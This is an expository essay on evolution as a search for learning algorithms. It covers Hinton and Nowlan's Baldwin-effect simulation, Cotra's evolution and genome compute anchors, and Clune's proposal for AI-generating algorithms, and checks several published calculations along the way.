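# Evolution as a search for learning algorithms, and whether AI can repeat that search

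## Evolution and lifetime learning as nested searches

An animal's behaviour comes from two processes that run at very different speeds. Natural selection changes the genes of a population over many generations, and learning changes an individual's nervous system within its lifetime. Genes build the brain systems with which an animal learns, so many researchers describe evolution as a slow search over ways of learning. Machine learning researchers call this kind of search meta-learning, the improvement of a learner by optimising how well it learns across many tasks. If the description is right, AI developers might run such a search themselves instead of designing learning algorithms by hand. How accurate the description is depends on what one takes evolution to have been searching for.

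### What selection can change in a learner

A learning algorithm is a procedure that uses experience to change something, such as connection strengths in a brain or numbers in a computer's memory, so that later behaviour improves. Turney's *How to Shift Bias* starts from the observation that a set of data is typically consistent with infinitely many hypotheses, so something other than the data must determine which one the learner adopts. In machine learning, this is called the learner's bias, a neutral term.

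Natural selection can act on the bias. For example, a foraging animal has to find out which berries make it ill, and a gene might affect how strongly one bad meal changes its later choices. If the change is too weak, the animal keeps poisoning itself, and if it is too strong, the animal gives up good food after a chance stomach ache. Animals whose learning rate suits their surroundings leave more offspring, so that rate spreads. The offspring inherit only the rate, and each has to learn for itself which berries are poisonous. The same gene would therefore work about as well in another valley with different berries.

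The limited capacity of genes is another reason to leave things to experience. According to *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (1990), genes specify coarse attributes of a nervous system, and experience then refines them in an environment that contains more information than the genes could represent.

### The two loops

Write θ for whatever changes in the learner during its life, and φ for whatever it inherits. At each step t the learner has some new experience, and

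θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), experience; φ)

where U is the update, the procedure that turns the old state and the latest experience into a new state. The inherited φ stays constant for the whole life. Running this update from birth to the last step, T, is the inner loop. The outer loop runs over many lives and looks for the φ that maximises

J(φ) = E[performance of θ(T) on task τ]

where E stands for the average over tasks τ drawn from some distribution, and over luck. An inherited setting earns credit in J only through what the learner has become by the end. A φ that produces clumsy newborns who improve quickly can therefore beat one that produces competent newborns who never get better. Nature is messier than this. Each animal lives once, in one set of surroundings, and an animal that dies while still clumsy leaves no offspring however well it would have learned.

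In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, Miconi (2021) built a network of 70 artificial neurons, all connected to one another, that fits the notation almost exactly. Each connection has an innate strength plus a plastic part, which is zero at birth and changes after every reward. Simulated evolution sets φ, which consists of the innate strengths and a coefficient for each connection that scales its plastic part. The plastic parts are θ. A lifetime consists of 400 trials of a single task. In each trial, the network receives two yes-or-no stimuli, one after the other, and must give a yes-or-no answer. Evolution used 14 such tasks. Miconi held back the task of judging whether the two stimuli match, along with the opposite task, judging whether they differ, so that no network could succeed by reversing the answers to a task it had evolved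 on.

After 1,000 generations, the networks could learn the withheld task within a lifetime from stimuli and rewards alone. Networks from generation 0, which had the same plasticity rule but random innate strengths, did poorly. So the outer loop had improved how the networks learned, and it can't have stored the answer, since the task never came up during evolution. But the withheld task closely resembled the others, because only 16 mappings from two binary stimuli to one binary response exist, and the networks had evolved on 14 of them.

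The cost of a search like this follows directly from the definition of J. The general way to score a φ is to let a learner live with it to the end, so each candidate costs one lifetime, each generation costs as many lifetimes as it has members, and

total computation = generations × population × computation per lifetime.

Miconi's main experiment ran for 1,000 generations of 500 individuals, each living for 20,000 time steps, which makes 10^10 updates of the network. Each update runs through about 4,900 connections, so the total is near 10^14 FLOP (a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication), or a few times more with the bookkeeping for plasticity. The search produced a learner for two-bit problems. Because the three factors multiply, a lifetime ten times as long makes the whole search take ten times as much compute. Frans (2021), in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes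 a Meta-Learning Objective*, calls the inner loop a common bottleneck for this reason, and notes that many methods avoid it by using only tasks that a learner can solve in a few updates. However, settings that look strong over a short lifetime can turn out badly over a long one.

### Three things an outer loop can find

People who say that evolution "found a learning algorithm" do not all mean the same thing, because φ can stand for quite different objects.

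φ can be a learning rule, the formula or program that determines how experience changes θ. In that case φ sits inside U. It can range from a single number, like the berry-eater's sensitivity to a bad meal, to the whole formula.

An outer loop can also keep the learning rule fixed and find an architecture or starting state suited to learning. In a brain, these would be which neurons connect to which at birth, and how strongly. Here φ determines θ(0) and the space in which θ can move, while U comes from elsewhere, usually a human designer. Much of the meta-learning that Frans surveys works this way, including methods that search for starting weights from which a network adapts quickly to a new problem.

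A network can also learn through its activity alone, with weights that stay fixed during life. The weights are then φ, and θ is the circulating pattern of activity, which records what the network has encountered and what was rewarded. U is the ordinary running of the network, so the code contains no separate learning rule.

Real systems mix these. In Miconi's networks, the plasticity coefficients adjust a hand-written learning rule, the innate connection strengths are a primed starting state, and the network's activity holds the memory of the first stimulus until the second arrives.

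### How learning can guide evolution

Lifetime learning, the inner loop, can also influence evolution, the outer loop. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin was trying to explain how complex instincts could evolve in small steps when half an instinct seems useless. As Turney reconstructs his answer, an animal that can learn may make up for the missing half within its lifetime, so the partial instinct is already useful. But learning takes time and energy and involves mistakes, so in stable surroundings selection will slowly replace the learned half with an inherited one. This process, which biologists call the Baldwin effect, looks like Lamarck's inheritance of acquired characteristics, but nothing an animal learns enters its genes.

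*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) illustrates the argument with a simulation that is still the standard example. Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 potential connections, which is useful only if every connection is set correctly. One of the 2^20 (1,048,576) combinations is good, and all the others are equally bad, even those with a single wrong setting. Each connection has its own gene, whose three possible forms (alleles) are right, wrong, and learnable. A learnable gene leaves a switch that the organism can set for itself. The organism learns by trying random settings of its open switches, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it hits the good combination.

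The population has 1,000 members, and in the first generation each gene is right with probability 0.25, wrong with probability 0.25 and learnable with probability 0.5. An organism's fitness, which sets its chance of becoming a parent, is

F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i)/1,000

where i is the number of guesses it used. An organism born with all 20 connections right scores 20, and one that never succeeds scores 1. Parents pass on the genes they were born with, learnable ones included.

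An organism with even one wrong allele cannot succeed, because guessing can't change that connection. Each gene avoids the wrong allele with probability 0.75, so all 20 avoid it with probability 0.75^20, or about 0.0032, which is roughly 3 genomes in the first 1,000. Even those three will probably fail. A genome with no wrong allele has about 13 learnable genes on average, and a guess gets all 13 right once in 8,192 tries. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, expected about two successes in the initial population and reported simulations that agreed, but his formula assumes that each of these genomes has only ten learnable genes. The expected number must be below one, because averaged over random genomes, a guess gets any given connection right half the time. Each guess therefore has a 1 in 2^20 chance of getting all 20 right, and the whole generation makes at most a million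 guesses. Accounting for how the number of learnable genes varies between genomes gives about 0.6 expected successes per generation, or roughly one every other generation.

One is enough, because of what learning does to the rest of the landscape. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, computed the expected fitness of a genome that has no wrong alleles, according to how many of its genes are learnable:

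| Learnable genes (the rest right) | Average guesses needed with no limit | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 256 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | none | 20 |

Without learning, every row except the last would read 1, so the fitness landscape would be flat with a single spike. With learning, the landscape has a slope, because each additional right allele makes success come sooner and raises the expected number of offspring. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close. Cooperation can also create a slope, because, like learning, it gives value to an incomplete set of right alleles. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, removed learning from the simulation and let random groups of four pool their genes, so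 that a group succeeded if, for each property, at least one member had the right allele. The average number of right alleles rose quickly from 6 to about 16 out of 20.

Little happens in the first few generations of the original simulation. Harvey finds that successful organisms typically appear between generations 5 and 15, with up to 20 times the fitness of their neighbours. Harvey also finds that within about ten generations of the first successful organism's appearance, half or more of the population's genes descend from it. In Houghton's account of the 1987 result, the wrong alleles are gone by about generation 20, and the genes have settled at roughly 55% right and 45% learnable.

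The second part of Baldwin's effect, in which instinct replaces learning, mostly does not happen. Hinton and Nowlan's explanation is that there is hardly any selection pressure to replace the last learnable genes. As the table shows, going from five learnable genes to none raises fitness only from 19.4 to 20. Harvey could not reproduce the plateau at which 45% of genes stayed learnable. In his runs of 500 generations, the learnable share fell to between 6% and 20%. But in 19 of 20 runs, at least one gene had become learnable in every member of the population, because of random drift and which genome happened to succeed first.

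### How much the simulation establishes

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that even if a perfect genome appeared, mating would break it apart, so it would leave fewer than one perfect descendant on average. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) redid the algebra in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* and found that it would leave more than one. An offspring takes its genes from one parent up to a random cut and from the other parent after it. When a perfect genome mates with a random one, the offspring is perfect about one time in 19. But a perfect genome is 20 times as likely as any other to be picked as a parent. Counting its matings as either the first or the second parent, it leaves about two perfect descendants per generation, so it tends to spread once it appears.

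Their simulations support this. In a population of 1,000 without learning, the perfect genome took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. With 100,000 organisms, it took over in 28 generations on average, about as fast as with learning. The learners' advantage also depends on carefully chosen numbers of genes and guesses. Santos and colleagues point out that with 30 genes instead of 20, and the same 1,000 guesses, even an arbitrarily large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

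The rest of the speed-up depends on a learning trial taking fewer resources than producing a new organism. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, ten generations of 1,000 organisms with up to 1,000 guesses each make nearly ten million guesses, for a problem with about one million possible answers. On a computer, checking a guess takes about as much computation as checking a genome, so trying every combination would take less computation than the simulation. Hinton and Nowlan's argument relies on biology, where a learning trial takes far less time and energy than producing a whole organism. Their point is sound for animals, but it gives an engineer no reason to expect that nesting one search inside another saves computation.

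The simulation also does not show how a learning algorithm might evolve. Its organisms guess at random from the first generation to the last, and selection changes only how much of the network they start with. In terms of the three kinds of φ, selection finds a primed starting state but does not change the learning rule. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* describes the procedure as stochastic search rather than true learning, and Belew treats blind guessing as a lower bound on what a realistic learner could do. Hinton and Nowlan expected better learning procedures to strengthen their argument, which seems right for problems with some structure to exploit, though their own example has none.

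They note in a footnote that the organism has to recognise the good combination when it finds it. This ability must exist before learning can guide anything. The condition may matter more for AI than the speed-up does, because an outer loop that is to produce learners must give the inner loop a signal of success, or find one.

As of 2014, Santos and colleagues saw no clear empirical evidence of a Baldwin effect in nature. One candidate was a population of dark-eyed juncos, small songbirds whose flexible breeding season helped them settle in coastal California. But nobody had shown that the changes first produced by this flexibility later became genetic, and without that step the juncos are only an example of flexibility being useful. The narrower claim that selection shapes how animals learn does not depend on the Baldwin effect.

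### From biology to a question about AI

The idea of building machines that improve their own learning took shape in the same years. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a few algorithms could not capture the essence of learning, which needs many strategies suited to different contexts. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn* (2020), a history of the field told largely through his own work, he calls the thesis his first publication on the subject and says the topic became popular only in the 2010s. In Montreal, Bengio and Cloutier (1991) described a more concrete programme. They treated the rule by which a synapse changes as a function with adjustable parameters. Many neurons share this function, and it depends only on local signals. They proposed to tune the parameters by gradient descent (repeated small steps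 in whatever direction improves the result) or by genetic algorithms, which imitate mutation and selection. These parameters are φ in the sense of a learning rule. By then, simulated evolution had rediscovered one textbook rule, the delta rule, in very small networks.

Evolution produced animals that learn, so at least one outer loop has succeeded. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, estimates that nervous systems performed about 10^41 FLOP of computation over the course of evolution, about 27 orders of magnitude more than Miconi's experiment. The question for AI is whether engineers must rediscover evolution's learning algorithms by hand or an automated search can find equivalents at an affordable price.

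## Evolution as an upper bound on the cost of finding a learner

The computation evolution used is a natural starting point for estimating how much an artificial search would need. Natural selection has no foresight, and most of what it acts on has nothing to do with intelligence. If such a process could produce the human brain, engineers who know what they are looking for should not need more computation than it did. At worst they could copy the process, and they could cut any waste they noticed. On this view, the computation evolution used is an upper bound on what it takes to find a learner as capable as a human.

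### The argument from a blind process

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI of that level before long, by which he means within centuries. Evolution had no intelligence to guide it, so people should be able to get there much faster by using theirs. A critic might reply that evolution needed outside help, a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. Chalmers responds by rewording the premise to say that evolution produced intelligence mechanically and without miracles, so anyone who believes in extraordinary luck must deny it openly. He finds the premise plausible but offers no evidence about how much luck was involved. He also thinks the main obstacle to AI is finding the right algorithms, but his argument does not estimate what finding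 them would take.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments. The argument from problem difficulty is that evolution's success is evidence that workable algorithms for intelligence are not too rare, so engineers will probably find one in some way. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that engineers can get similar results by running simulated evolution on fast enough computers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the argument from problem difficulty needs an independent reason to trust engineers' ingenuity, and that anyone who trusted it enough would not need the example of evolution. Only the argument from evolutionary algorithms lets us calculate how much computation the search would take.

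### Counting the computation in nervous systems

In simulated evolution, most of the computation would probably go into running the candidate brains, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Giving each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, makes 10^24 neurons, and they add a factor of ten for all other animals. The cost of simulating 10^25 neurons for a billion years then depends on how detailed each neuron has to be:

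| Model of a neuron | FLOP per neuron per simulated second | Total for a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, treating neurons in groups | 1 | 3×10^41 |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 3×10^44 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2×10^6 | 4×10^47 |
| Realistic, with many compartments per cell | about 10^10 | 4×10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom express the computation required as the speed of a computer that could finish the search in a year, and give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The upper figure matches the last row of the table, but the lower one seems to be an error, since their own inputs give 10^34. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and they concluded that even another century of Moore's law would not make computers fast enough.

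Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the estimate that people now cite most. She wanted to know when developers would be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She considered six biological reference points, or anchors. For the evolution anchor,

total computation = time since the first neurons × computation per second in all nervous systems.

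Neurons probably appeared when animals split from other complex life, some 600 million years ago. That is about 2×10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16. For the second factor, Cotra starts with nematodes, tiny worms of which about 10^21 are alive at any moment. The best-studied species has around 7,500 synapses, and she credits each worm with 10^4 FLOP per second, or roughly one operation per synapse. Together the worms perform 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP per second. Today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 each, perform about 7×10^24, so the largest brains and the smallest contribute similar amounts. But humans have been numerous only very recently, while tiny animals have probably been abundant throughout. Cotra therefore takes the worms' 10^25 as the average for the whole period:

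10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP.

This is close to the top row of the table because Cotra's worms also take very little compute to simulate. If the details of how a neuron works matter for learning, the total could rise by many orders of magnitude.

She thought it about 90% likely that the amount of computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The other 10% covers the possibility that more is needed. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%, because she thought one of the smaller anchors would probably suffice. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, call the anchor a soft upper bound, which seems a fair description.

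One of Cotra's two main reasons to expect that engineers could beat evolution was that evolution is wasteful. Wild populations are as large as their habitat can support, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival in the wild is a noisy test of ability. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and that much of its selection power goes into contests between parasites and immune systems. They think avoiding this waste would save many orders of magnitude, but say nobody knows whether the number is 5, 10 or 25.

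Her other reason is that machine learning had already matched some animal abilities with very little compute. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Over the course of evolution, animals' nervous systems together performed that much computation in a hundredth of a second. However, people designed AlphaStar's learning algorithm, so its training did not repeat the search for one. The example shows that a good learner can acquire a skill with little compute, which is not quite the same as showing that it takes little compute to find a good learner.

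### Searching over genomes

Natural selection acts on genomes, which are far smaller than the brains they help to build. Cotra's genome anchor asks what the search would cost if engineers could also search over something that small. She estimates

training computation = F × H × D.

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in about as much information as a person does in one second. H is the horizon, which is how much subjective time must pass before anyone can tell whether a change to the model helped. D is the number of trials of length H, and it grows with the number of parameters.

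For the genome anchor, Cotra sets F at 10^16, ten times her estimate for a human brain. She puts H between 1 and 32 years, with an average of about five, because it takes much of a lifetime to see whether a change to how an animal learns is useful. She uses 7.5×10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. Her median result is 3×10^33 FLOP, about 30 million times less than the evolution anchor. Each trial takes about 1.7×10^24 FLOP, so her total is enough for about two billion trials, or two to three per byte. An ordinary neural network with the same F would have around 3×10^14 parameters and, with similarly long horizons, would need about 10^38 FLOP.

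She doubted that anyone could build such a model soon. Each parameter in an ordinary network takes part in 1 to 100 operations per step, but each parameter in this model would have to govern millions. Researchers would need to work out how genes give rise to a brain or invent something equally compact, and even then gradient descent might not be able to search that space.

Cotra tested the genome anchor on a smaller case. Mouse genomes are about as long as human ones, but mouse brains take much less computation to run. If the anchor is right, finding a learner a tenth the scale of a mouse brain, using hour-long trials, should take about 3×10^23 FLOP, which she priced at $2.25 million. As of 2020, researchers had tried and failed to train models that learn unfamiliar games within minutes. Cotra counted this as substantial evidence against the anchor and gave it a weight of 10%. She found it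 more plausible as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training has to consist of long trials.

### How lucky Earth may have been

Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. They would see that success in their past whether nearly every living planet produced intelligence or, in Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, only one in 10^1000 did. A simulated rerun of evolution, however, could fail. If one planet in N succeeds, finding a learner by rerunning evolution takes about N × 10^41 FLOP on average, and we cannot infer N from our own existence. The 10^41 figure is therefore an upper bound only if Earth's history was fairly typical.

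Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like themselves exist. This makes easily evolved intelligence overwhelmingly more probable even before considering any fossil evidence, which some find hard to accept. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random draw from the observers who actually exist. The evolution of intelligence on one's own planet is then no evidence about N, so the evidence has to come from other features of Earth's history.

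Some of those features suggest that the step from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals was probably not a fluke. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a small wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory and tool use separately from our lineage, as did crows and elephants after their ancestors split from ours. Intelligent observers were bound to find a clever species among their own ancestors, but not in other lineages. By Shulman and Bostrom's account, however, nervous systems themselves evolved only once. Human-level intelligence also evolved only once. Either step could have been unlikely, and observer selection could hide that.

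The timing of evolution also suggests that intelligence requires few hard steps, where a hard step is one that would usually take longer than a planet's whole habitable period. If n hard steps must happen in sequence, the chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to t^n. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, assuming that a little over a billion years remain. Among planets that complete all n steps, the share that do so this early is 0.8^n, which is 21% for seven steps and about two in ten billion for a hundred.

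This limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. A step with odds of one in 10^30 would have the same effect on the timing as a step with odds of one in ten. If the improbable part was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it, because they start with working computers. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the researcher Ege Erdil estimated the size of the correction using a model of how often civilisations arise. He concluded that it adds at most six orders of magnitude, and none if the abilities that matter all evolved within the last ten million years.

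### Paying for the environment

Cotra counts only the computation inside nervous systems. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate a world. Shulman and Bostrom had noted that evolution took place in a physically realistic world that did not have to be simulated.

How much this adds depends almost entirely on how detailed the world has to be. Sempere mentions the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5×10^11 FLOP per second, and present-day simulations of the atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running either for a billion years would add between 5×10^27 and 4×10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. But these figures assume a single shared world. If each of 10^21 worms needed surroundings as detailed as one Minecraft player's, the total would be about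 5×10^48 FLOP. A much more detailed proposal, from the blogger Meandering Moose, is to simulate life and its surroundings atom by atom. That would take 10^60 FLOP at one FLOP per atom per second, a rate Ahuja and Schmidt consider far too low.

One reply is to estimate how detailed a world could be simulated with the existing computing budget. Giving the environment as much computation as the nervous systems would only double the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, 10^25 FLOP per second gives every ten-metre square about 2×10^12 FLOP per second, which is in the range of a graphics card. That would allow fairly detailed physics everywhere, and a simulation could save computation by neglecting empty areas. Shulman and Bostrom also think that an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably be better for evolving intelligence than a close copy of nature.

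I think these replies are reasonable as engineering, but they weaken the argument for a ceiling.

The bound is appealing because evolution worked under the conditions on Earth. Nobody has shown that it would also work in a less detailed environment. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to define the least detailed environment that would suffice and gave up, partly because any answer would rest on speculation about what evolution might have needed, not on what it used.

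They turned instead to Erdil's approach, which starts from sunlight rather than a count of neurons. The Earth takes in about 4×10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so a given energy supply limits the amount of computation possible. Erdil roughly adjusts for the inefficiency of real physical systems and for sunlight that plays no part in evolution, and estimates 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replace the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human body, assuming that the average joule reaching the Earth supports less computation than a joule of human food. This gives an upper bound of about 2×10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure.

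The agreement is weaker support than it looks. A billion years of sunlight is 4×10^33 joules. A body that runs on 100 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP per second performs 10^13 FLOP per joule, so the method as they describe it gives 4×10^46 FLOP, about two million times their result. Erdil's deduction for unused sunlight would explain a factor of 100 to 1,000, and their document does not account for the rest. The method also does not cover the environment, since simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself.

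### Whether computation is what is missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects biological anchors altogether. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, he argues that AI advances through new ideas, such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models. No amount of computation would have turned Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, into GPT-3, and the algorithms of 2020 are likewise a poor basis for predicting how much computation later ones will need. He expects new ideas to bring powerful AI much sooner than the anchors suggest. Carl Shulman and others reply that researchers tend to find the best algorithms for a given amount of computation soon after it becomes available, so hardware still determines the pace of progress.

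Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason not to read 10^41 as a prediction, but it does little to weaken the figure as an upper bound, which remains valid after any discovery that reduces the computation AI needs. Eliza is also a fixed program, so extra computation can't improve it. A search over learning algorithms can in principle find ideas that nobody has had, as long as its search space contains them.

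That condition may be hard to meet. Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, points out that evolution explored brains with elaborate feedback, wiring that changes during life, and more complicated update rules than artificial networks use. She thinks researchers do not yet know how to specify a space that includes such designs. If the space leaves out every good learner, a search through it will not find one, even with 10^41 FLOP.

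### The distance from present training runs

Epoch AI, which tracks the computation used in AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. It already ranked first in September 2025, according to the background notes to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Larger runs may well exist, because Epoch AI counts only announced models whose computation it can estimate. On Cotra's figures, nervous systems performed as much computation every 50 seconds as Grok 4's entire training run.

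The evolution anchor is 2×10^14 times larger. Epoch finds that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the gap would close in about 20 years. Epoch's uncertainty range runs from fourfold growth a year, which would close the gap in 24 years, to sixfold, which would close it in 18.

Growth at that rate is very unlikely to last so long. Shulman and Bostrom put the improvement in ordinary computers at tenfold every 6.7 years, or 1,000-fold over 20 years. Spending would have to grow by the remaining factor of 2×10^11. Starting from $100 million today, spending on a single run would reach $2×10^19, more than 100,000 times the world's annual output. Growth may slow much earlier. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of it since 2018, and Epoch AI notes that the total could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop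 getting longer.

AI would not necessarily have to wait for the gap to close, because the evolution anchor is an upper bound and the computation actually needed is an unknown amount below it. Grok 4's training computation and the evolution anchor also measure different things. Nearly all of Grok 4's computation went into the inner loop, training one model with a learning algorithm that people had chosen. The evolution anchor also covers the outer loop, including every lifetime on which natural selection acted. A developer with 10^41 FLOP could repeat a run of Grok 4's size 2×10^14 times, changing the learning algorithm each time.

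## The case for letting automated search build the whole system

Repeating a training run with a different learning algorithm each time only helps if something chooses the algorithms and supplies tasks to test them on. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, proposed automating this whole process. He defines an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) as a system that automatically learns architectures, learning rules and training environments in order to produce general AI, by which he means, roughly, AI that is at least as smart as people.

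### The manual path

Clune thinks most AI researchers, usually without saying so, follow what he calls the manual path, looking for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time. A typical paper introduces or improves a single block, such as convolution (applying the same small filter across a whole image) or a way to stop a network from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. He lists nearly 60 candidate blocks, calls the list very partial, and asks how long it will take to find the right version of each.

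Someone would then have to combine dozens or hundreds of these blocks into one machine. Blocks interact, so a version of one block that works well with some blocks may fail with others. Many blocks are hard to inspect, so it is difficult to tell which one to fix when the machine does badly. The most ambitious combinations Clune knew of in 2019 joined about six to thirteen blocks. He also doubts that research culture suits the job, because it rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year. Combining the blocks might take a very large team years or decades, like the Apollo programme.

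The number of possible machines does grow quickly. If the only choice is whether to include each block, 13 blocks allow 8,192 machines and 60 allow about 10^18. But an automated search faces the same combinations, so it needs either a lot of computation or a good way to choose which ones to try.

An AI-GA would also need some starting ingredients, which might include artificial neurons, populations of agents and separate niches for them to compete in. Clune hypothesizes that this list is shorter than the list of parts of a mind, and therefore easier to get right, but he offers no count. He also says that if the manual path turned out to need only a few simple principles from which everything else is learned, he would consider that closer to his own approach, which makes the hypothesis hard to test.

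### The three pillars

Clune divides the work into three pillars. In the notation used earlier, two of them search over the inherited settings φ and the third searches over the tasks τ.

- **Meta-learning architectures.** A search program tries out different network designs and keeps those that learn well. By 2019 a program of this kind had produced the best-scoring network on ImageNet, a widely used test of image classification.
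- **Meta-learning the learning algorithms.** Clune and his colleagues used an outer loop to produce small networks in which some neurons switch learning on and off in other parts of the network. These networks learned new tasks without overwriting old ones, although the tasks were simple. Clune also puts searches for good starting weights here, along with networks that learn through their activity alone.
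- **Generating effective learning environments.** A program invents the worlds or problems on which agents train, including the reward that defines success in each. POET, which Clune helped to create, invents obstacle courses for a simulated robot while the robot learns to cross them.

The outer loop in any of these can use gradient descent, reinforcement learning or simulated evolution. Clune objects to calling AI-GAs an evolutionary approach, partly because they don't require an evolutionary optimiser and partly because many machine learning researchers have dismissed evolutionary methods.

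Clune proposed automating the design of environments as well as the learning algorithm, because researchers would otherwise still have to choose the tasks on which the outer loop judges the algorithm, as Miconi did. Designing environments has since become expensive even for ordinary training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *SPADE* that major AI companies are considering budgets of more than $1 billion a year for it. If environments are generated automatically, someone must still decide what makes one good, and Clune admits that he does not know what the generator's reward should be. He is betting that finding a general principle for making useful environments will be easier than writing a full curriculum.

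### Three reasons to bet on search

Clune's first argument comes from the history of machine learning, and his main example is computer vision. For decades, programmers tried to write vision systems by hand, with poor results. They then designed detectors for edges and textures, such as the HOG and SIFT feature sets, and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. From about 2012, networks that learned their own features from data performed better, and the same approach worked across many vision tasks. Speech recognition and translation followed a similar course. Clune expects that learning methods themselves will also come to be learned rather than designed by hand.

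The example gives him only partial support. The networks that displaced SIFT learned which features to look for, but people designed their convolutional architecture and training algorithm. Vision therefore shows that learned knowledge can beat hand-written knowledge, but not that a learned learning algorithm can beat a hand-designed one. Architecture search is a closer precedent. Vision researchers also had labelled photographs, which let them check at every stage whether a change had helped, and nobody has anything comparable for general intelligence.

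Clune's next reason is that search can use more computation as it becomes available. He cites Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who argues that simple methods that exploit computation tend to win over the long run. A faster computer lets a search try more candidates immediately, but it doesn't speed up researchers' thinking as much. However, the manual path needs less computation, so it is ahead until computers are fast enough for the search, and Clune was unsure whether that would happen before the manual path succeeded.

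His other reason, like Chalmers's, is that evolution has already worked. He therefore calls learning as much as possible the only approach that is certain to be able to work, though Earth may have been lucky, which weakens that certainty. Clune wants to keep whatever made evolution productive and leave out the rest, which he predicts will save orders of magnitude of computation. As with a simplified environment, engineers might leave out something that mattered.

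Clune thought his path was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, but he was highly uncertain and believed either could do so. In the near to medium term, he expected the manual path to produce better and more useful systems. He argued that even a 1–5% chance of AI-GAs getting to general AI first would justify much more investment than they were receiving.

### Why the search should not aim at intelligence

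An environment generator could aim to make agents more intelligent, but that requires a definition of intelligence and a way to measure it, and neither exists. Clune thinks even a perfect test would be a poor guide, for two reasons.

One problem is that the reward would be sparse, so almost every candidate would get the same score. Clune borrows an example from the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagine breeding bacteria for human-level intelligence by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, so selection cannot favor one over another until something already has the intelligence of a child. The reward is also sparse in Hinton and Nowlan's problem when the organisms cannot learn.

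The other is that the reward would be deceptive, meaning it would favour changes that lead away from the goal. The microwave oven came out of radar research. A funder who wanted one before radar existed, and who rewarded engineers for heating food faster, would have got better stoves. A search that follows such a reward ends up at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though far better designs exist.

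Aiming directly at a target can work when the learner is already fairly close to it. Clune and his colleagues built a generative teaching network, a teacher that makes training images for a second network, the student. They tested the student on real handwritten digits and adjusted the teacher by working backwards through the student's whole learning process. The student learned four times faster from the teacher's images than from real digits, even though the images looked nothing like digits to a person. Even a bad student gets some digits right, so the test results could guide the adjustments throughout.

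For general AI, Clune prefers open-ended search, which keeps generating new challenges along with agents that can meet them. He hopes general AI will eventually appear among those agents. He models this on ecosystems, where gazelles create an opportunity for cheetahs, and cheetahs create one for the microbes that live inside them. Nobody has to define intelligence in advance, and Clune says we will recognize it when we see it.

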